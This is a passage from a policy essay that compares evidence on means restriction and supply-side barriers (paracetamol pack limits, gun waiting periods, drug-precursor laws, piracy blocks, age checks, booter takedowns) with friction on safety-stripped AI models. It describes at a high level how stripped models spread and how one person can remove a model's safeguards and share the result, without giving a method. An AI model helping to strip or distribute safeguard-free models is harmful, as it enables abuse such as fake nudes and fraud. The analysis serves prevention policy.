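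The evidence makes a moderate effect in England and Wales more likely than none. Substitution is almost impossible to measure because the estimated reduction, about 68 deaths a year among some 4,800 suicides (1.4%), is too small to detect in the national total. Lim and colleagues saw no rise in other methods over the period.

### Who the pack limit could stop

Gunnell and colleagues also interviewed 60 patients in an Oxford hospital who had survived larger overdoses. Half had taken the overdose within an hour of first seriously thinking about doing so, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Only seven had thought about it for more than a week. More than half already had tablets at home. This shows how a pack limit could work even though anyone can get around it. A person who acts within minutes uses whatever tablets are at home, and smaller packs probably mean there are fewer of them.

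Of the 58 patients who answered the question, 52 said they would have done the same if packs had been smaller. Nine patients had known about the limit and split their purchases. But the sample did not include people who took a smaller overdose, or none, because of the limit. Interviews with users of stripped models would have the same flaw, since they would leave out anyone whom a gate had deterred.

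As in Sri Lanka, the number of attempts did not fall. The Oxford hospital treated an average of 567 paracetamol overdoses a year before the law and 602 afterwards. Earlier research by the same group found that people took fewer tablets per overdose, which would explain how deaths could fall when attempts did not.

Tightening the limit further may achieve little. Ireland introduced smaller packs than Britain in 2001 and allowed only one per sale. Gunnell and colleagues compared overdoses in the two countries and found no significant difference in their typical size, because people in Ireland used more packs. In *Paracetamol*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill (2026) said that a 2024 review had rejected smaller packs for Britain because customers can buy more than one. The medicines regulator is now considering legislation against excessive sales (The Pharmaceutical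 Journal, *MHRA is ‘exploring legislative actions’ to restrict paracetamol sales, says health minister*, 2026). Australia nevertheless cut its own pack sizes from February 2025, and its regulator, the TGA, cited the harm from intentional overdoses as the reason.

### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make people wait a set period before they can buy a gun. Except in the few sales that fall through, the buyer still gets the same gun, so any benefit must come from the delay. Sarchiapone and colleagues report that a new owner's risk of suicide by firearm drops steeply once a week has passed since the purchase. This fits with some people buying a gun during a crisis, and it suggests that a wait of about a week would cover the period of highest risk.

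Steeg and colleagues' overview includes only one study with direct evidence on waiting periods. It found lower rates of firearm suicide in states that required either a background check or a waiting period. Because the study combined the two, it can't isolate the effect of delay, and the reviewers had very low certainty in the result. States with such laws may also differ from other states in gun ownership. The overview doesn't estimate how often waiting periods alone lead people to switch to other methods. Waiting periods also don't affect access to guns people already own.

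A simple calculation shows how much depends on the length of the crisis. Suppose that half of the people who form an intention lose it within a time h, half of the rest lose it in the next h, and so on. A wait of length d then outlasts the intention of this share of people:

1 − 2^(−d/h)

A seven-day wait is long enough for 99% of them if h is one day, 15% if h is a month, and just over 1% if h is a year. The same delay can therefore protect far better against an impulse than against a plan.

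### The comparison with AI models

These cases support friction on AI models only if AI misuse meets the same conditions that made the restrictions work. Five of these conditions seem to matter most.

| Condition | Medicine packs | A downloaded stripped model | A hosted stripped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the intention brief? | Often | Depends on the misuse | Depends on the misuse |
| Must each person obtain the means afresh? | Yes | Yes, but any shared copy will do | Yes, and the operator can check every use |
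| Do stocks run out? | Yes | No | Users hold no stock |
| Are the substitutes less harmful? | Often | Seldom, if another stripped model is available | Seldom, if a rival service is available |
| Can one person supply everyone? | No | Yes | Yes, until the service closes |

**Brief intentions.** Nobody seems to have asked people who misused an AI model how long they had thought about it beforehand. The operator of a hosted service could find out indirectly by making new customers wait for a randomly chosen time, from a minute to a day, and recording how many came back. If a one-hour wait halved the number of customers whose first requests were abusive but drove away few others, the comparison with suicide prevention would be much stronger.

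Pack limits and bridge barriers are per-user frictions, because anyone who wants a second pack of tablets must make a second purchase and everyone who comes to a bridge meets its barrier. A gate on an original AI model is a one-time friction, since the first person to get past it can strip the model's safeguards and share free copies with people who never have to pass the gate.

Restricting new supplies of tablets or pesticides gradually reduces how much people have on hand, because households and farmers use up what they already own. A downloaded AI model doesn't run out. Someone who installed a safety-stripped model last year to write fiction still has it when they are furious with a former partner, and restrictions on downloading introduced since then won't affect them.

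This comparison does suggest one benefit of friction at installation. If fewer people set up a stripped model out of mild curiosity, fewer will already have one when they feel an impulse to misuse it. One-command installers have the opposite effect, just as larger packs of pills leave more in the home. So for impulsive misuse, the number of people who already have a working stripped model may matter more than how long a new one takes to set up.

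Sri Lanka's bans and the British pack limit reduced deaths without reducing attempts, because the methods still available were less lethal. The easiest replacement for a stripped AI model is usually another stripped model, which is just as permissive. Friction would do more good if it pushed people towards ordinary models, which complied far less often in Tech Against Terrorism's tests. An older or weaker stripped model could also be a less harmful substitute for tasks that need great skill, such as finding new flaws in software, but it would make little difference for writing abusive messages.

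Physical products such as tablets and pesticides can't be copied, so restrictions on them never had to deal with a single supplier serving everyone. Information about suicide can spread freely, however, and Cox and colleagues describe an attempt to limit it. Sensational press reports had accompanied a sharp rise in suicides on Vienna's underground railway, with 9 deaths and 10 other attempts in the first half of 1987. Newspapers then received guidelines on responsible reporting. Deaths fell to 2 and other attempts to 1, and both stayed low for the rest of the study.

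Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway after such an exceptional peak. Still, less publicity apparently made a difference, even though the public hadn't forgotten what it already knew. This gives some support to hubs that keep stripped models out of their search results and rankings, even though they can't recall the copies. The comparison is loose, since a person in crisis is not searching for a product the way a hobbyist searches for a model.

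### Which kinds of misuse resemble the health cases

Image abuse is probably the closest match among the common harms. A person who is angry with a classmate or former partner can upload a photograph to an undressing site and have a fake nude within minutes. Some would presumably drop the idea if they had to install software, prove their identity or wait until the next day. This is an inference from how easy the tools are to use, since AI Forensics recorded what people requested but not how they came to request it. Other users, including the most prolific makers of celebrity models, are plainly not impulsive.

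Even for impulsive users, a barrier on one site may achieve as little as the barrier on one bridge did in Toronto. Most of the leading image-editing demos are equally permissive, so a user turned away by one could easily try another. A rule that covers every operator, like the European Union's ban on such tools, is more similar to the change in the gas supply. Its effect will depend on how many people switch to sites it doesn't cover or run models on their own computers.

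The research on means restriction may apply almost directly to a second case, a person in crisis who turns to a chatbot, whether the danger is to that person or to others. Samuel Hunter's worry about the tone of stripped models concerns people like this. An ordinary model that declines and suggests help may get such a person through a bad night, rather as the staff did on the Bristol bridge. Few people in that state would set up a stripped model from scratch, but they might use one already on their computer or one they could reach with a single message on Telegram. A hosted service can rule out the subject of self-harm, as Abliteration says it does, but anyone who runs a stripped model at home has no operator to set such a limit.

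Planned crime is a poor match for the suicide evidence. A fraud group that intends to send scam messages for a year will not lose interest during a week's wait, and it needs to obtain a model only once. It can also spread the effort of passing a gate over thousands of victims. Friction may still deter some of these criminals if they are as work-averse as the cyberattackers that Allodi and colleagues studied. But work-averse criminals weigh effort against reward rather than act on a passing impulse, so a small delay would not be enough. The friction would have to make the stripped model less profitable than what they already use.

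Attacks meant to kill many people can be impulsive or planned. Someone who lashes out after a humiliation may be as impulsive as the Oxford patients, and a refusal or a delay could matter a great deal. A person who spends months acquiring materials has already overcome larger obstacles than a download form, and the health studies give no reason to think that such a gate would stop them.

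## Drugs, pirated media, age checks and attack services: experiments in other markets

A suicidal crisis is often brief, but someone who wants free films, pornography or a drug will probably still want it next week. That gives them time to look for a substitute when a barrier blocks them, and most people who want a safety-stripped model have that time too. Researchers have closely measured the effects of several barriers in these markets. Most greatly reduced use of whatever they targeted but had much less effect on total use, and sometimes no detectable effect.

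### Cold medicines and methamphetamine

Some American cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, which small illegal laboratories turned into methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of customers' reach. Most also required identification, and 24 made shops keep a log of buyers. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the laws' different starting dates to separate their effects from national trends.

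The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by about 36%. Discoveries fell by 54% for laboratories that could make two to eight ounces at a time, but by only 22% for larger ones, and the 22% fall was not statistically significant. After accounting for laboratory size, production capacity fell by about 26%. The true fall may have been larger, because the logs helped some police departments find laboratories.

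Users seem to have been unaffected. A gram had cost about $49, and the estimated change in price was less than $3 in either direction. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, or in arrests for the class of drugs that includes methamphetamine. They think supplies from outside each state, especially from Mexico, made up the difference.

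That is plausible, but the laws may also have affected too little of the supply for anyone to notice. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that laboratories with a capacity below 10 pounds made 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed in 2004. If their output fell by 26%, the national supply would have fallen by only about 9%, even if imports had not risen to make up the difference. The workplace tests could rule out a fall of 10% or more in positive results, but perhaps not one of 9%. They also count users better than they measure how much each person takes.

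A much larger disruption in the mid-1990s cut off a major source of the ingredients, which did raise prices and reduce drug-related harm for a time. The size of the shock seems to matter, although the market recovered even from this one.

One study of the cold-medicine laws is harder to reconcile with these results. In a preliminary paper, *Drugs and Crime in the US*, D'Este (2015) found almost the same fall in the number of laboratories, 37%, but also a fall of 8% to 16% in property and violent crime. It is not obvious why crime would fall if people were using as much methamphetamine as before. The laboratories themselves may have attracted crime, or the drug tests may have missed a fall in consumption. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Dobkin and colleagues counted drug arrests rather than other crimes.

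The medicine limits added friction for people making drugs. Hobbyists who strip safety features from AI models are like the small laboratories, since users can turn to larger suppliers if the hobbyists give up. A model is also much easier to import than a drug.

### A painkiller designed to resist abuse

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, which made the pill attractive to misuse and very dangerous. In April 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped sending the original to pharmacies. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

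Heroin deaths more than tripled over the same four years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To find out whether the new pill was responsible, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Until 2010, heroin death rates were almost equal in the two groups and followed the same trend. They then rose much faster where misuse had been common. Each additional percentage point in a state's earlier misuse rate was associated with two to four more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013.

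Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on overdose deaths, because the additional heroin deaths largely offset any fall in deaths from other opioids. They calculate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths up to 2013. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states, because it assumes that the relationship found in that comparison holds for the whole country.

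In a review, Compton and colleagues dispute that the new pill was a main cause, since heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that deaths rose slightly from 2007 but reply that this doesn't explain the sudden change in 2010. They also found that earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. This is strong evidence that the new pill contributed, whatever its exact share.

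The harm could cancel out the benefit even though only a minority of users switched to heroin, because heroin was far more dangerous. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or less than a quarter of everyone surveyed, had turned to heroin.

AI developers who build safeguards to resist removal, for instance by filtering the training data, are also trying to make a product harder to misuse while keeping it available. They face two difficulties that Purdue did not:

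- **The old product remains available.** By December 2011 the original pill made up only 0.6% of OxyContin prescriptions. Older AI models with weaker safeguards stay online, and other developers keep releasing new ones.
- **One person can defeat the safeguard for everybody.** Websites explained how to get round the new pill's defences, but each user had to do the work again for each pill, and most probably found it too much trouble. Someone who strips a resistant model can share the result.

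On the other hand, people who can't strip a resistant model will seldom turn to something more dangerous, as some OxyContin users did. They will probably use another stripped model of about the same ability, so the safeguard will achieve little. But if the resistant model is much more capable than the alternatives, they will have to settle for a weaker one, and the safeguard will do some good.

### Blocking one pirate site or many

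British courts ordered the country's main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. The films and programmes stayed online. Users could look for another site or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied all three waves with data from a company that paid people to let it record their browsing. They had data on 24,620 individuals for 2014, but for the earlier waves the company released only averages for ten groups of users. For each wave, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had rarely used them, since a block should affect heavy users more.

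| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Down 80% to 95% | Up for sites that use torrents | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80% to 90% | Down for file-hosting sites, but not for torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | Up 7% to 12% |

The last two columns show the blocks' estimated effects after allowing for general trends. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference between the waves to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Many people who lost access to The Pirate Bay already knew another piracy site. After the later waves, fewer people knew one that still worked, and an unfamiliar site might infect their computer.

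Another possible explanation is that large waves of blocks frightened people. Danaher and colleagues think this less likely because fear should have reduced visits to both file-hosting sites and torrent sites. In 2013, some of the blocked sites had collected links to files on hosting sites, and visits to the hosting sites fell but visits to torrent sites did not.

A simple model shows why the number of blocked sites matters so much. Suppose each user knows k equally popular sites, chosen at random, and a court blocks a share s of all sites. The chance that a user has no familiar site left is roughly

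s^k

If someone knows three sites, the chance that all three are blocked is about 13% when the court blocks half of all sites, and 73% when it blocks nine-tenths. Most of the effect therefore comes from blocking the last few sites. A good search engine weakens the effect because it helps people find sites they didn't know. Danaher and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which moving pirate links down the search results significantly increased legal viewing. This is encouraging for a hub that hides stripped models from its search results.

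It is hard to say how much of the difference in results between blocking one site and blocking many came from the number of sites. Netflix launched in Britain only four months before the Pirate Bay block, so people who gave up piracy in 2013 or 2014 had a better-established legal alternative. The later blocks also added to the earlier ones.

The Pirate Bay block may also have reduced piracy more than its reputation suggests. The heaviest users' visits to the site fell from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. But some probably used untracked copies of the site or downloaded more on each visit, and unusually heavy users tend to cut back over time even without a block. The evidence is stronger that blocking one site did not lead people to pay for legal services.

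Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each wave, so people may have found new piracy sites later. Their research centre receives money from the American film industry's trade association, though they say the association had no control over the work. In TorrentFreak's article *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher said the centre guarantees his right to publish results based on studio data, whatever they show.

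Earlier studies of piracy enforcement had conflicting results. Closing Kino.to, a German site that collected links, did not increase legal viewing, and new sites replaced it. A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay had no lasting effect on piracy. But closing Megaupload, which stored the files itself, raised digital film revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. Danaher and colleagues suggest that removing the files works better than removing one route to them, because the files are harder to replace.

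A model hub stores the files itself, as Megaupload did, but deleting a stripped model is easier to undo than closing Megaupload was. Megaupload held more than 25 million gigabytes, which nobody could easily upload again. A stripped model can fit on a laptop, and anyone who has downloaded it can put it back.

### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to verify that their visitors were adults, and 24 other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors from most of these states. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

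In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used synthetic control, the method used in the MrDeepfakes study, to estimate how the laws changed Google searches. They published their analysis plan in advance. They estimated that three months after the laws passed, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51% and searches for the main site that ignored the law had risen by 48%. In the version published in 2026, they reported that searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

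These percentages show that people looked for alternatives, but not how many found them. A 48% rise for a less popular site could represent far fewer searches than a 51% fall for Pornhub. Google may also assign a VPN user's searches to the wrong state.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems with browsing records from about 550,000 Americans, whose home locations they knew even when a VPN disguised them. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading pornography sites before the restrictions:

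- About 50 had been on sites that ignored the laws, where viewing could continue as before.
- About 30 continued on sites that had restricted access, apparently through VPNs.
- About 10 moved from those sites to ones that ignored the laws.
- About 10 ended.

Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from continued viewing on the restricted sites, which might include a few brief visits to a page saying that the site was closed. The effects held steady for the two months they studied. They found no significant move to obscure sites, probably because the well-known ones were still open.

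Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time on all pornography sites fell by only 8%. Measuring Pornhub alone would have greatly exaggerated the laws' effect. A developer who adds a gate to a model could make the same mistake by counting only downloads from the gated page.

The study's main weakness is that its participants were all adults, while the laws were meant to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would get round the laws more easily than adults. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without them, which suggests the opposite. The data also leave out private browsing and come mostly from desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones.

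VPNs mattered far more here than in the British piracy study, where even the heaviest users of the sites blocked in 2014 later visited VPN providers' websites only about 0.2 times a month. The measures are not equivalent, since someone who has installed a VPN has little reason to visit the provider's site again. VPNs may also have become more familiar in the intervening decade. If so, the same barrier will stop fewer people as ways around it become easier to use.

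### Free access to uncensored news

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested removing a barrier, whereas the studies so far tested adding one. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, while others stayed behind the government's filters. The experiment included 1,400 students according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, but 1,800 according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*.

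Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang also encouraged some of them to visit foreign news sites for a limited period, partly by paying $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students kept reading after the encouragement ended. They spent 3.4 more minutes a week on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only access, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for bypassing censorship. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

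The experiment weakens Scott Alexander's main example of a trivial inconvenience, because students still didn't seek out the political news when Chen and Yang removed the trouble of reaching it. In terms of the threshold model, most of them expected too little benefit to read it even when doing so took almost no effort. Friction may still have contributed indirectly, because people who have never had access to a newspaper have little chance to find out that they like it.

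For stripped models, this suggests that an easy tool adds few users unless people already want what it offers or someone gives them a reason to try it. A popular video or forum recommendation might therefore spread these models more than making set-up even quicker would, and its effect could last, as the effect of the temporary payments did. The comparison is limited because many stripped models are advertised for sexual content, which needs less introduction than foreign news.

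Chen and Yang also found that students passed on only a little of what they learned. They calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained free access. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in a summary by the American Economic Association. Stripped models can spread with less help from their users, because strangers can find an uploaded copy by searching.

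### Attacks for hire

Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working. Their operators market them as stress-testing tools, but anyone with a few dollars can use one to attack somebody else (FastNetMon, *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services*, 2025). In *Intervening in the market for DoS-for-hire services*, the criminologist Ben Collier describes the customers as young people with almost no technical skill, many of whom think the attacks are legal and do little harm. These customers resemble people who use a stripped model through a website or Telegram bot because they couldn't set one up themselves.

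Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared the timing of police action with about five years of attack records. Some of the records came from decoy computers that imitated the kinds of server booters use to magnify their attacks. A summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation gives the main results:

- Arrests reduced attacks for about two weeks, after which activity returned to normal.
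- Prison and other sentences had no widespread effect, because attackers in one country took no notice of sentences in another.
- The FBI's takedown of booter infrastructure at the end of 2018 suppressed the market for months.

Collier and colleagues list two other measures that worked. One was closing the booter section of Hack Forums, a site where operators found customers. The other was British police advertising that warned potential customers. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure* says the evidence suggests that such messages could be a powerful way to prevent crime, but also raises the question of who should hold the police to account for using them.

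Adverts are a very light friction, since anyone can ignore them. They may work on booter customers because many of these customers are new and believe they are doing nothing wrong. A hub could show a short warning to people who search for undressing tools. The warning would probably have less effect on people who search for "abliterated" models, because people who use that term seem to know what they want already.

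The evidence on booters comes from the timing of a few police actions, so other events could have contributed to some of the falls. A large effect is still believable, because most booters close within a few weeks anyway. The business also depends on a few people who do the tedious work of running servers, which customers can't do themselves.

Hosted services for stripped models also depend on running servers, so a wide takedown could interrupt them in the same way, but models that people had already downloaded would keep working.

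### Substitutes, breadth and skill

| Barrier | What remained available | Effect on the target | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on cold medicines | Supplies from larger producers and abroad | Laboratories down 36% | No detectable fall in drug use |
| Abuse-resistant OxyContin | Heroin and other opioids | Misuse down about 40% | No net change in overdose deaths |
| Block on The Pirate Bay | Many other piracy sites | Visits down 80% to 95% | No lasting rise in legal viewing |
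| Block on 53 piracy sites | Fewer familiar piracy sites; paid streaming | Visits down 88% | Legal viewing up 7% to 12% |
| Age checks on pornography sites | Two of the three largest sites; VPNs | Time on Pornhub down 54% | Time on all such sites down 8% |
| Takedown of booter infrastructure | Surviving booters | Booters lost their infrastructure | Fewer attacks for months |

The barriers had the least effect on total use where a familiar substitute was easy to get. But the number of substitutes matters less than how good and how harmful they are. Heroin alone was enough to cancel the benefit of the new pill, whereas people who switched to Netflix were doing what the courts wanted.

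A broad barrier works better than a narrow one because it removes several substitutes at once. The best evidence is the piracy study, which compares narrow and broad blocks in one country, and the booter results are consistent with it. The age checks were meant to be broad, but sites that accounted for half of all viewing ignored them, so the barrier was narrow in practice.

Users' skill seems to matter mainly when no ready-made substitute exists. Visiting a different pornography site takes no expertise, and installing a VPN takes little. Booter customers were unusually easy to stop because their only alternative to another booter was to build an attack system themselves. A barrier that stops unskilled people can fail later if somebody turns the skilled work into a product, as VPN companies did.

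These are only six cases, and the researchers measured different things, from deaths to website visits. The pattern is a reasonable guide to what a new barrier might do, but nobody has tested it by predicting a result.

If this pattern holds for AI models, a gate on one original model should have little effect, because users can choose among thousands of stripped models and need no special skill to switch. Coordinated action by the main hubs, Ollama and the hosted services would be closer to the block on 53 piracy sites. It would probably work better if people also had an acceptable alternative, as film pirates had in Netflix. For many users, that might be a mainstream model that writes lawful adult fiction or helps with legitimate security work.
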